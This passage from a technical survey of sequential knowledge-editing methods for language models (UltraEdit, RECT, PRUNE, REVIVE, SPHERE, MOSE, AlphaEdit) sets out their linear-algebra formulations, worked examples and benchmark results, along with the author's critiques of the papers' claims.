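UltraEdit is one of a family of editors that control the strength of an edit without searching for a target value. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the component these editors share "lifelong normalisation". RLEdit also uses it, and trains a second network by reinforcement learning to produce the updates.

For each fact, these editors take the key k and the value gradient g, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wk. The negative of g is the direction in which a small change in the output would make the new answer more likely. The raw size of g depends on the fact, the layer and the state of the model. UltraEdit therefore keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of every coordinate over all the edits so far, and uses

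g̃ = (g − m) / σ

When a batch of n facts brings the total to N, the mean moves by n/N of the distance to the batch's own mean. UltraEdit also normalises the key in the same way, to get k̃. It then finds the update by ridge regression:

minimise ‖ΔK − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The columns of K are the keys, and each column of V is a requested change in output, −γ‖k̃‖²g̃. Ma and colleagues set the step size γ to 0.000001 or 0.000002 in experiments with their own version of the method. The calculation does not require the new answer to reach a particular probability.

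Both methods adjust the strength of an edit, but anchoring uses one length measured on the unedited model for the whole stream, whereas normalisation uses running statistics that follow the model as it changes. Unlike anchoring, normalisation also changes the target's direction, because it subtracts the average gradient and rescales each coordinate separately. Subtracting the average should reduce interference, since it removes a component that many edits share and that would otherwise accumulate.

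The two methods also bound different quantities. Anchoring fixes the length of the value after the edit, so the identity limits the whole matrix. Ma and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared norm of each update and show that unrelated updates tend towards right angles to each other. The norm of the summed updates can still grow like the square root of their number.

In their proof, Ma and colleagues also assume part of what they set out to explain. The proof requires the average gradient's drift to shrink faster than 1/t after t updates, but bounded updates guarantee only that the drift stays bounded. As evidence, they show that the running estimates change less as editing continues. But a running mean over all past edits would change less anyway, because each new batch has a smaller weight. The stabilising loop they describe is plausible but remains partly a hypothesis.

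Ma and colleagues made 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral-7B with their method, StableEdit, which adds a warm-up phase to UltraEdit and corrects for correlations between coordinates. It scored 78.9 / 72.6 / 47.4. In the main ablation, which removed normalisation, it scored 39.1 / 38.2 / 41.6. They describe this as a dramatic collapse, but the unedited model has the same three scores to within 0.03 points, so the edits evidently did almost nothing, rather than damaging the model. Raw gradients are so small that a step size γ chosen for normalised gradients barely changes the weights. A fair test would choose a new γ for the version without normalisation.

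A second experiment, by Ma and colleagues, is more persuasive. It compared results on the later half of a stream of edits, with and without the earlier half before it. Earlier edits would normally hurt later ones, but with normalisation the later edits did better after them, probably because the running statistics had become more accurate. StableEdit uses this effect in its warm-up, which makes 2,000 extra edits before the main stream. Replacing those edits with medical facts changed the results by only 0.43 points on average, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on what the facts are about.

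These editors handle far longer streams than MEMIT or AlphaEdit. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit facts in batches of 100, StableEdit had an edit success of 72.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and UltraEdit had 69.0%. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit, largely because it doesn't need to search for a target. But normalisation isn't sufficient by itself. MEND and a related method, MALMEN, also use it, and both failed on most of the streams of about 20,000 edits.

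Ma and colleagues did not test on CounterFact, where UltraEdit seems to do poorly. Liu and colleagues ran it on the full CounterFact stream with Llama-3-8B, and it scored 60.1 / 52.9 / 43.9, far below the 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 of AlphaEdit with anchoring. They wrote one fact per update, while Ma and colleagues used batches of 100, so the smaller updates may account for some of the gap. Another possible cause is that a small step along the gradient is enough to reinforce an answer that already has a reasonable probability, but not to replace one that the model strongly favours.

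## Limiting which entries, singular values or angles change

Two updates with the same norm can do very different amounts of damage, because the norm doesn't show which weights changed or which keys the change affects. Several methods therefore limit which entries change, how far the update can stretch any one direction, or which directions it can change, either as well as or instead of limiting its size. One method rotates the existing matrix instead of adding another matrix to it.

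### Keeping the largest relative changes

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared every entry of an update with the weight it changes:

δᵢⱼ = |Δᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|

After a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, only 20% of the weights had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 sequential edits, 73% had. The researchers argued that each update contains many minor changes that contribute little to the new fact, and that these accumulate until the model overfits to the edits.

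Their remedy, RECT (relative change in weight), ranks the entries of each update by δ, keeps the top 40% and sets the rest to zero:

Δ̄ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ if δᵢⱼ is in the top 40%, and 0 otherwise

This method holds 60% of the weights fixed during each update. Zeroing those entries can only reduce the update's norm, but the method doesn't limit the norm of what remains. It also ranks the entries again for each update. If the selections were independent, ten updates would leave only about 0.6% of the weights unchanged.

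Relative change is a questionable measure of importance. Changing an entry adds Δᵢⱼkⱼ to the output, and this product doesn't involve the old weight Wᵢⱼ. A weight close to zero can therefore have a very large δ even if changing it barely affects the output.

Dropping entries can also change the outputs for preserved keys, because the preservation term often limits changes to these outputs by making the contributions of several entries cancel. Suppose one row of an update is (0.5, −0.5). It raises the output for a new key (1, −1) by 1 and leaves the output for a preserved key (1, 1) unchanged. If the old weights are 0.1 and 1, the relative changes are 5 and 0.5. Keeping only the entry with the larger relative change leaves (0.5, 0). This reduces the norm from 0.71 to 0.5, but it also halves the intended change to the new key's output and raises the preserved key's output by 0.5.

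In the original tests, on GPT-2 XL and Llama-1-7B, RECT kept more than 94% of edit success and paraphrase performance, and scores on unrelated facts improved. General ability held up better on most tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. Keeping a random 40% of the entries worked less well, so the ranking is somewhat informative. Keeping only the top 20% damaged the edits. Gu and colleagues did not settle whether the method would still work for larger numbers of edits.

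### Compressing the largest singular values

A more global way to describe a change uses singular values. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate mappings:

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each mapping takes the part of a key that lies along the input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and sends it out along the output direction uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest:

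κ = σ_max / σ_min

A matrix with a high condition number stretches some directions far more than others, so small errors in its output can cause large errors in the input recovered from it.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, argue that a rising condition number is what limits sequential editing. They ask how far a stored key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value. For a square, invertible W, the answer has a simple bound:

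‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κx / (1 − κx), where x = σ_max(Δ) / σ_max(W)

Here k̃ is the key that would now produce the old value, and κx must be below 1. For a given relative change x, a higher condition number allows a larger shift. When they edited Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the condition number rose quickly and general ability often fell sharply at the same time. They inferred that the 201st edit could disturb the model far more than the first.

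Their own measurements weaken this inference. The condition number rose because σ_max(W) grew, while σ_min(W) stayed about the same. But σ_max(W) cancels in the bound, because κx equals σ_max(Δ) / σ_min(W). Suppose the singular values of W range from 1 to 10 and an edit has a largest singular value of 0.1. Then κ is 10, x is 0.01, and the bound is 11%. If earlier edits have raised the largest singular value of W to 50, κ is 50, but x is 0.002 and the bound is still 11%.

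The argument also concerns the wrong quantity, because earlier layers determine the key and the model doesn't adjust it to recover an old value. The change in output, ‖Δk‖, measures damage to a stored fact directly, and it can't exceed σ_max(Δ)‖k‖. This bound is a good reason to limit the largest singular values of the cumulative change, whatever happens to the condition number.

PRUNE, the method of Ma and colleagues, does exactly that. It decomposes the cumulative change, leaves its singular vectors alone, and compresses every singular value σ̂ that exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix, here written s:

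σ̄ = σ̂ if σ̂ ≤ s

σ̄ = s + log_α(σ̂ / s) if σ̂ > s

A larger α means stronger compression, and PRUNE uses values of 1.2, 1.5 and e (about 2.72). The largest singular value of the cumulative change was 7.46 after 10 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B and 935 after 200. If s were 10, PRUNE would reduce 935 to 14.5 with α = e, or to 34.9 with α = 1.2.

The top singular value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the two top singular values. After compression, the edited matrix therefore satisfies

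σ_max(W̄) ≤ 2s + log_α(σ̂₁ / s)

where σ̂₁ is the largest singular value before compression, assuming that it exceeds s. The bound grows only logarithmically, but it doesn't cover the smallest singular value, which the remaining change could still push towards zero. PRUNE consequently has no guaranteed limit on the condition number, although in practice it kept the number much lower. The logarithm has another quirk. With α = 1.2, it enlarges values just above the threshold if s is below about 5.5.

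The directions of the change remain free, as do all singular values up to s. This limit is loose, because a change can be as strong as the strongest mapping in the original matrix and remain unaltered, even if it overwrites something important.

The original results were good for their time but covered a few hundred edits at most. Ma and colleagues wrote zsRE facts into Llama-2-7B one at a time. After 100 edits, MEMIT alone scored close to zero on four general tasks, while MEMIT with PRUNE scored close to the unedited model. Even with PRUNE, MEND lasted only about 20 edits. Compressing several times during editing worked better than compressing once at the end. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, repeated compression raised edit success after 500 CounterFact edits from 56.8% to 84.6%.

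### RECT and PRUNE on longer streams

Both methods now serve mainly as baselines, and the 2026 results differ on how well they perform. Zhang and colleagues edited 10,000 facts in batches of 100. In the 2026 conference paper *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues edited 4,000 facts one at a time. Each cell gives edit success, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score.

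| Test | MEMIT | RECT | PRUNE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B, 10,000 facts | 62.3 / 55.0 / 48.1 | 60.2 / 54.9 / 50.6 | 60.0 / 55.7 / 48.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CounterFact, GPT-J, 10,000 facts | 54.0 / 52.7 / 53.6 | 63.6 / 55.3 / 56.7 | 52.9 / 51.5 / 53.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, 10,000 facts | 70.6 / 62.4 / 55.9 | 86.5 / 69.5 / 55.7 | 57.6 / 54.0 / 52.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
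| zsRE, Llama-3-8B, 10,000 facts | 0.1 / 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| zsRE, GPT-J, 10,000 facts | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 23.6 / 22.0 / 12.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL, 10,000 facts | 53.0 / 46.3 / 12.8 | 29.8 / 27.2 / 6.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 2.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B, 4,000 facts | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 56.9 / 32.9 / 25.2 | 78.9 / 71.4 / 57.6 | Xu and colleagues |
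| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B, 4,000 facts | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.0 / 47.5 / 35.8 | 81.2 / 78.6 / 68.2 | Xu and colleagues |

In the longer batched tests, PRUNE was no better than MEMIT overall, and on GPT-2 XL it was clearly worse. RECT helped on GPT-J but not on Llama-3-8B. On GPT-2 XL, RECT did better than MEMIT on CounterFact but much worse on zsRE. However, Zhang and colleagues list the same zsRE scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on that model, so one of the entries may be a mistake. In the one-at-a-time tests, PRUNE and RECT both beat MEMIT by a wide margin, and PRUNE did much better than RECT.

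The shorter stream can't explain all of this. In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, which also wrote one fact at a time, RECT and PRUNE on Llama-3-8B collapsed after about 400 edits, no later than MEMIT. The scoring rules probably differ too, since a broken model scores about 50%, not zero, under CounterFact's usual two-way comparison. Tuning may also matter, since four people who worked on the 2026 conference paper also worked on both RECT and PRUNE and may know which settings suit these methods.

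MEMIT's own scores vary just as much between laboratories. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B and the same batch size, its edit success after 10,000 facts was 96.5% in the ENCORE paper and 0.08% here. A gap that large must come from the set-up, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested NSE (neuron-level sequential editing), which limits each update to the neurons that respond most to the fact. After 10,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3-8B, it scored 77.6 / 44.4 / 86.1. The neighbourhood score was close to the unedited model's 89.7, but fewer than half of the reworded prompts gave the new answer. Restricting the update this way protects other facts partly by making the new ones apply to too few wordings.

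### Protecting the leading singular directions

PRUNE treats all directions alike, which Zhang and colleagues argue is its main weakness. They claim that a model's general ability depends mostly on the leading singular directions of its weight matrices, and that repeated edits corrupt these directions. They support this with three experiments on the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B.

The first experiment used matrices rebuilt from only their largest singular components. The "top 5%" are the few largest components whose singular values add up to 5% of the total. These components alone recovered 62.6% of the original performance on four GLUE tasks. This suggests that a small subspace holds much of the model's ability, but each task has only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed could keep a similar share.

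The second experiment divided the directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the total, and added random noise of equal Frobenius norm to one group at a time. The damage was severe for the top two groups and almost absent for the bottom three.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the top groups contain fewer directions. When noise of fixed norm ε is spread over n input directions, each direction receives noise with an average squared length of ε²/n. If the top group has 100 directions and the bottom one has 1,000, this average is ten times larger in the top group. Comparing groups with equal numbers of directions would show whether the leading directions are more fragile or just received more noise each.

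The third experiment tracked the leading directions during the 20-batch MEMIT stream that ended in collapse. By the end, they were almost at right angles to the original directions. The similarity between low-rank versions of the edited and original matrices, built from the top 10% of components, also fell sharply.

Neither measure proves that the edits destroyed the original mappings. Suppose W maps (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), and an edit changes the second output to (0, 5). The second direction now has the largest singular value, 5, so the similarity between the leading components before and after the edit drops from 1 to 0. But the edited matrix still maps (1, 0) to (2, 0). The timing also makes a causal explanation harder to support, because edit scores and GLUE performance fell quickly after the tenth batch, while the low-rank measure dropped sharply only after about the fifteenth.

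The remedy, REVIVE, is a stronger test of the idea. It first decomposes W and finds the smallest k for which the top k singular values make up a share τ of the total. The usual setting is τ = 0.1. It then writes the editor's update in terms of the same directions,

Δ = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔvⱼ

and deletes every term in which either i or j is at most k. This leaves

Δ_safe = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over i > k and j > k

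The filtered update does not change the outputs for the k leading input directions, and it adds nothing along the k leading output directions. Those k singular values and their vectors therefore stay exactly the same. The filter does not constrain anything else, including the size of the update. Zhang and colleagues point out that the leading directions stayed perfectly aligned throughout 10,000 edits with REVIVE, but the algebra guarantees most of this, so it isn't separate evidence for the theory.

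The main description of REVIVE uses the singular directions of the original matrix, but the experiments recompute them from the current matrix before each update. If an edit grows large enough to enter the top group, REVIVE then protects it too, and an original direction may lose its protection.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, adding REVIVE raised MEMIT's scores from 62.3 / 55.0 / 48.1 to 95.6 / 84.6 / 62.2. On zsRE, they rose from almost zero to 83.5 / 79.9 / 32.0. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT with REVIVE still scored 91.9 / 79.7 / 56.9. Across editors, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on the general tasks after 10,000 edits. REVIVE adds about 2% to MEMIT's editing time.

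REVIVE also raised MEND's edit success from zero to 81.2% after 1,000 single zsRE edits on GPT-J. Its benefit evidently doesn't depend on the least-squares formulas.

The REVIVE filter combines better with some restrictions than with others. With REVIVE, edit success on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B was 95.6% for MEMIT and 98.9% for NSE, but 92.7% for RECT and 80.6% for PRUNE. Once the filter protects the leading directions, compressing the remaining change seems mostly to weaken the edits.

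The threshold τ involves a trade-off between preserving old facts and learning new ones. On Llama-3-8B, raising τ from 0.05 to 0.30 increased the neighbourhood score from 59.7 to 71.9 but reduced the paraphrase score from 86.0 to 67.6. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to this setting, which is fair for edit success, which fell from 94.5% to 88.9%, but less so for paraphrases.

These results are good evidence that an update's direction matters as well as its size. A useful control would remove an equal number of randomly chosen directions, or scale MEMIT's updates to the same norm as the filtered ones, to separate the two effects.

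### Keeping the weight directions spread out

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, start from a different property of the matrix. They treat each row of W as the weight vector of one neuron and scale it to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Hyperspherical energy measures how crowded these points are:

HE = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖⁻ˢ

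where ŵᵢ is the scaled row and s is a positive exponent. The energy is low when the rows point in well-separated directions and high when they cluster. With s = 2 and two rows at right angles, it is 1. At 60 degrees it is 2, and at 10 degrees it is about 66. The lengths of the rows play no part.

To test whether this predicts failure, Liu and colleagues wrote 5,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B with six methods. Drops in the editing scores coincided with sudden changes in energy, and AlphaEdit, which maintained its scores longest, also kept the energy steadiest. As with the norm, the correlation is weak evidence that these changes cause the failures, because a method that damages the matrix will change almost any statistic computed from it.

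They also offer a theorem, in which ΔV is the total squared change in output on stored knowledge and K is a constant that depends on the original weights:

ΔV ≥ (ΔHE / K)²

A large change in energy therefore implies a large change in outputs. The theorem assumes that the stored keys are at right angles to one another, have length 1 and cover every direction. Under that assumption ΔV is ‖Δ‖², so the theorem only shows that the rows can't move relative to one another unless the weights change. The proof also uses the original rows and not the scaled ones, so its "energy" depends on length as well as angle. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the change in outputs, the outputs can change a great deal while the energy stays constant.

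The method itself, SPHERE, never computes the energy. It finds the directions along which the rows of W have the most weight, which are the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. It then replaces the update Δ with

Δ_proj = Δ(I − αUUᵀ)

With α = 1, this removes the leading directions completely. A smaller α only weakens them.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, so SPHERE with α = 1 is the input half of REVIVE's filter. It leaves the outputs for the leading input directions unchanged but, unlike REVIVE, lets the update add to any output direction. The two methods use nearly the same formula, although they are based on quite different theories. Good results for either therefore support protecting the leading directions, but can't show whether this works by preserving general ability in a small subspace or by keeping the rows spread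 out.

SPHERE's main experiments use AlphaEdit as the base editor, so they apply this projection in addition to AlphaEdit's own. Liu and colleagues wrote 15,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. On both datasets, they counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top prediction.

| Dataset | Unedited | PRUNE | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with SPHERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 35.4 / 34.2 / 38.0 | 10.4 / 10.1 / 9.6 | 86.6 / 81.3 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 84.7 / 45.4 |
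| CounterFact | 0.5 / 0.4 / 18.1 | 1.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 / 0.6 | 52.9 / 32.1 / 5.0 |

The improvement on CounterFact is large, but nearly half of the edits still failed, and the model lost almost three quarters of its correct answers about similar subjects. RECT scored close to zero on both datasets. On Qwen2.5-7B, with a stream of only 5,000 facts, PRUNE reached 47.9% edit success on zsRE, against 42.0% for plain AlphaEdit. The unedited model already scored 35.3%, so neither method had written many facts that lasted.

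### Rotating the matrix

Xu and colleagues reject the usual form of the update. In their view, adding one matrix after another inevitably spoils the norm and the condition number, and earlier remedies only delay this. Their method, MOSE (multiplicative orthogonal sequential editing), multiplies the edited matrix by an orthogonal matrix R:

W′ = RW, where RᵀR = I

An orthogonal matrix rotates vectors, and may also reflect them, without changing their lengths. The proof that it preserves the norm takes one line. The squared Frobenius norm is the trace of WᵀW, and

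(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

A matrix has as many singular values as it has rows or columns, whichever is fewer, and they are the square roots of the largest eigenvalues of this same product. So the singular values and the condition number stay the same. The input directions also stay the same, but each output direction uᵢ becomes Ruᵢ.

None of this means that the matrix still returns the right values. Take a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, and rotate its outputs by 90 degrees:

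W = [2 0; 0 1], R = [0 −1; 1 0], RW = [0 −1; 2 0]

A stable norm or condition number rules out certain kinds of damage, but it doesn't prove that the stored knowledge is intact. Suppose W = [2 0; 0 1] and R = [0 −1; 1 0], where semicolons separate rows and R rotates vectors by 90°. Both W and RW have Frobenius norm √5 and condition number 2. In this example, even the hyperspherical energy is unchanged, because the rows are still at right angles. But for the key (1, 0), W returns (2, 0) and RW returns (0, 2). For the key (0, 1), the output changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Every output of RW is at right angles to the correct one.

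The same problem affects one of the demonstrations for MOSE. Xu and colleagues multiplied the edited matrix of Llama-3-8B by a series of random orthogonal matrices and showed that its norm and condition number stayed the same, while both rose under ROME and MEMIT. This confirms that orthogonal multiplication preserves both quantities. But a typical random rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions sends nearly every output to an unrelated direction, so a model edited this way would almost certainly be useless.

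What makes MOSE an editing method is how it chooses R. It keeps MEMIT's two goals and searches only among orthogonal matrices:

minimise λ · average of ‖RWk₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖RWkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. Since R leaves the length of each output unchanged, expanding the squares leaves only the cross terms to worry about. Minimising the error is then the same as maximising the trace of RᵀM, where

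M = λWCWᵀ + VKᵀWᵀ

If the singular value decomposition of M is PSQᵀ, the best choice is R = PQᵀ. The trace being maximised equals the trace of (QᵀRᵀP)S. The matrix in brackets is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries can't exceed 1, and R = PQᵀ makes them all equal to 1. With no new facts, M is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so R = I is a solution and the weights can stay as they are.

Besides the singular values, MOSE preserves the length of the output for every key and the angle between the outputs for any two keys. An edit can change only the orientation of the whole set of outputs. This rules out the growth described by the *Norm Anchors* identity, because a new value always has the same length as the old one. MOSE can therefore match the direction of a target value but not its length, unless the target is as long as the old value.

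A rotation is also less selective than an added matrix. MEMIT changes the output for a key according to how much that key resembles the edited one. R acts after W, so its effect depends only on the value. If Malaysia and Thailand have different keys but similar values, a rotation that moves Malaysia's value has to move Thailand's by a similar amount, while an added matrix could change one and leave the other almost unchanged.

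Despite this limitation, MOSE reportedly scored 98.9 / 98.6 / 89.7 on Llama-3-8B after 4,000 single CounterFact edits, compared with 90.2 / 82.6 / 78.3 for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 99.8 / 99.0 / 91.0. With 500 updates of 10 facts each, its scores on Llama-3-8B were 94.2 / 93.6 / 88.2.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the rotation, because MOSE also chooses which layer to edit by how strongly each one responds to the fact, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. When Xu and colleagues used a fixed layer, as ROME does, performance was clearly worse. An additive editor with the same choice of layers would be a fairer comparison. A stream of 4,000 edits is also short by current standards, since AlphaEdit often still works at that point and fails later.

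## Protecting stored facts and earlier edits

Filters on singular directions protect facts indirectly, by protecting the parts of the matrix that are expected to store them. Limiting how an update affects the facts' keys is more direct. An update Δ changes the output for a key k by Δk, so the output stays the same if and only if Δk is zero. An editor can use this condition to protect the outputs for keys that ordinary text produces and for keys of facts that earlier edits wrote. AlphaEdit, a baseline in many of the comparisons so far, protects both.

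### Projecting the update away from ordinary keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start with a matrix K₀ whose columns are 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text. They then build a projector in three steps:

1. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are also the eigenvectors of C.
2. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01.
3. Put the remaining eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix Û and set P = ÛÛᵀ.

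The method adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would also be zero, so the outputs for all 100,000 keys would stay the same. The directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero make up the null space of the sampled keys.

Let K and V hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ the keys of all earlier edits. AlphaEdit then solves

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

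The first term writes the new facts, the second limits the size of the update, and the third penalises changed outputs on the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT's preservation term is gone, because the projection is supposed to do its work. The solution is

ΔP = (V − WK)KᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Later papers give the size term a default weight of 10, which turns I into 10I. P has to be computed only once, and the projection adds a single line to MEMIT's code.

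After 2,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for edit success, 94.2 for paraphrases and 67.9 for neighbourhood prompts, compared with 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. That test used too few facts to show AlphaEdit's limits. In *LyapLock*'s experiments on the same model, with batches of 100, AlphaEdit's edit success was 99.2% after 2,000 facts, 97.3% after 5,000 and 72.6% after 10,000.

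### A hard version of MEMIT's preservation term

For the first fact in a stream, with residual r and a weight μ on the size term, AlphaEdit's solution reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (μ + ‖Pk‖²)

The edit moves the output for key k by a fraction ‖Pk‖² / (μ + ‖Pk‖²) of the residual, so only Pk, the part of the key that survives the projection, contributes to the edit. If a fact's key lies entirely in the ordinary directions that P removes, Pk is zero and the fact can't be written.

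MEMIT penalises changes to the matrix along each eigenvector of C with weight λcᵢ, or λcᵢ + λₙ with a norm penalty, so the weight rises smoothly with how much ordinary text uses that direction. In AlphaEdit, the weight is μ for eigenvalues below the cut-off and infinite for those above it. Liu and colleagues derive the connection formally in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. As λ goes to infinity, MEMIT's update moves into the null space of the preserved keys and takes AlphaEdit's form, apart from the size term.

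AlphaEdit and MEMIT with a norm penalty can produce similar updates, as the two-dimensional example from the discussion of norm penalties shows. Ordinary keys used the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all, and the new key was (1, 0.1). If AlphaEdit blocks the first direction and μ is 0.01, its update is (0, 5), which delivers 50% of the missing value. MEMIT with a norm penalty of the same strength gave (0.005, 4.74) and delivered 48%. The two methods are roughly equivalent whenever heavily used and unused directions are clearly separate. In real keys they are not, so AlphaEdit's result depends heavily on the cut-off between the directions it blocks and those it leaves open.

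### How far the guarantee reaches

AlphaEdit's guarantee normally holds only approximately. With 100,000 sampled keys and 14,336 dimensions in Llama-3-8B, K₀K₀ᵀ normally has no zero eigenvalues, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector and leaves no room for edits. AlphaEdit instead keeps directions in which keys from ordinary text have small components.

The cut-off also means nothing without a scale. Applied to the sum K₀K₀ᵀ, a threshold of 0.01 is 100,000 times stricter than when applied to the average C. The following calculations use C, the scale on which MEMIT's λ works. If every direction that survives has an eigenvalue of at most ε, then

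average of ‖Δk₀‖² ≤ ε‖Δ‖²

for any update inside the projected space. All updates share the same P, so the bound holds for the cumulative change too. With ε = 0.01 and a cumulative change of norm 10, the average squared disturbance on the sampled keys can reach 1. AlphaEdit's protection of stored facts therefore depends on keeping the norm small, which the exact version would not require.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the disturbance directly and called it knowledge leakage. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B it grew steadily under AlphaEdit, and was often larger than under MEMIT. That looks odd for a method with a hard constraint, but the prices account for it. In a direction where C has an eigenvalue of 0.01, MEMIT with λ = 15,000 charges 150 and AlphaEdit charges 10. MEMIT is the cheaper of the two only where the eigenvalue is below about 0.0007. Between those values, AlphaEdit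 offers less protection than the term it removed. (The BetaEdit paper gives the cut-off as 0.02, which would widen the gap.)

Even an exact projection would protect only the sampled keys. Text unlike the sample can produce keys with components in the "free" directions. Ordinary text can also do this after edits to lower layers change the keys in higher layers.

### The term for earlier edits

The penalty on Kₚ has nothing to do with the projection, and any least-squares editor can use it. I.e. MEMIT, editing one fact at a time, becomes

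Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

This is called history-aware or history-regularised editing. It needs only a running sum of the matrices kkᵀ, so storage doesn't grow with the number of facts.

In a small example, λC is the identity, and W starts at zero and returns a single number. The first fact has key (1, 0) and target 1. MEMIT's update is (0.5, 0), which raises the output for that key from 0 to 0.5. The second fact has a similar key, (0.8, 0.6), and a target of −0.6, which is 1 below W's current output for that key. Without the history term, the second update is (−0.4, −0.3), and the first fact's output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. With the history term, the update is (−0.24, −0.36), and the first fact's output drops only to 0.26, but the second fact's output moves 0.40 toward its target instead of 0.50.

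The term has a large effect on real models. In their BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues wrote CounterFact facts one at a time, with and without the term, and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the top prediction. After 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, success was 79.7% without the term and 96.8% with it. After 2,000 edits, success was zero without the term on all three models they tested, and at least 95.6% with it.

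Fang and colleagues give a formula for sequential MEMIT that includes past keys, but the MEMIT scores in their original AlphaEdit comparison are so low that the baseline probably ran without them. If so, part of the gain they credit to the projection came from the term for past keys. When the BetaEdit paper tested both methods with this term, neither was better in every case. After 5,000 single CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had 87.1% edit success and AlphaEdit had 0%, while on GPT-J AlphaEdit had 95.9% and MEMIT had 74.5%.

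### Does remembering earlier edits shrink the cumulative change?

The BetaEdit paper uses a theorem to explain why the history term, which protects earlier edits, should also protect everything else. If no two updates have a negative inner product, the cumulative change has a smaller Frobenius norm with the term than without it. In outline, the proof is that the term turns each new update away from the directions of past ones, so the updates add up to a smaller total change.

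The condition as stated isn't quite enough to guarantee the result. Suppose λC is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, the first key is (1, 1), the second is (1, 0), and the two residuals are orthogonal with length 1. The condition holds because the updates have an inner product of zero with or without the history term. But the cumulative change has a norm of 1.10 without the term and 1.20 with it, because protecting the first key lengthens the second update by adding a compensating entry in the second coordinate, where λC is small. The result is therefore better read as a tendency.

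Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured a consistently smaller cumulative change with the history term, and the gap widened as edits accumulated. They also tried three other ways to shrink the change: doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, applying RECT, and replacing the past keys with the keys of randomly chosen subjects. Each reduced the change somewhat but lowered edit success. The random keys are the most useful control because they enlarge the inverted matrix in much the same way as the real past keys, so the benefit apparently depends on remembering the right keys.

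### Why remembered keys can reproduce a single batch

Under certain conditions, history-aware least-squares updates applied in sequence produce exactly the same matrix as one large batch.

Let Lⱼ be the total cost after j facts, with the preservation term measured from the unedited matrix W₀:

Lⱼ(W) = λ · average of ‖(W − W₀)k₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖², summed over the first j facts

Suppose that Wⱼ minimises this cost, as the batch solution does. The cost is quadratic and its derivative at Wⱼ is zero, so a further change Δ raises it by exactly

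Lⱼ(Wⱼ + Δ) − Lⱼ(Wⱼ) = λ · average of ‖Δk₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖Δkᵢ‖²

The right-hand side contains only the latest change. It is also precisely what history-aware MEMIT penalises. Minimising it together with the error on a new fact (k, v) is therefore the same as solving the whole problem again with one more fact, and the answer is

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + (v − Wⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹, where Aⱼ₊₁ = λC + the sum of kkᵀ over all j + 1 facts

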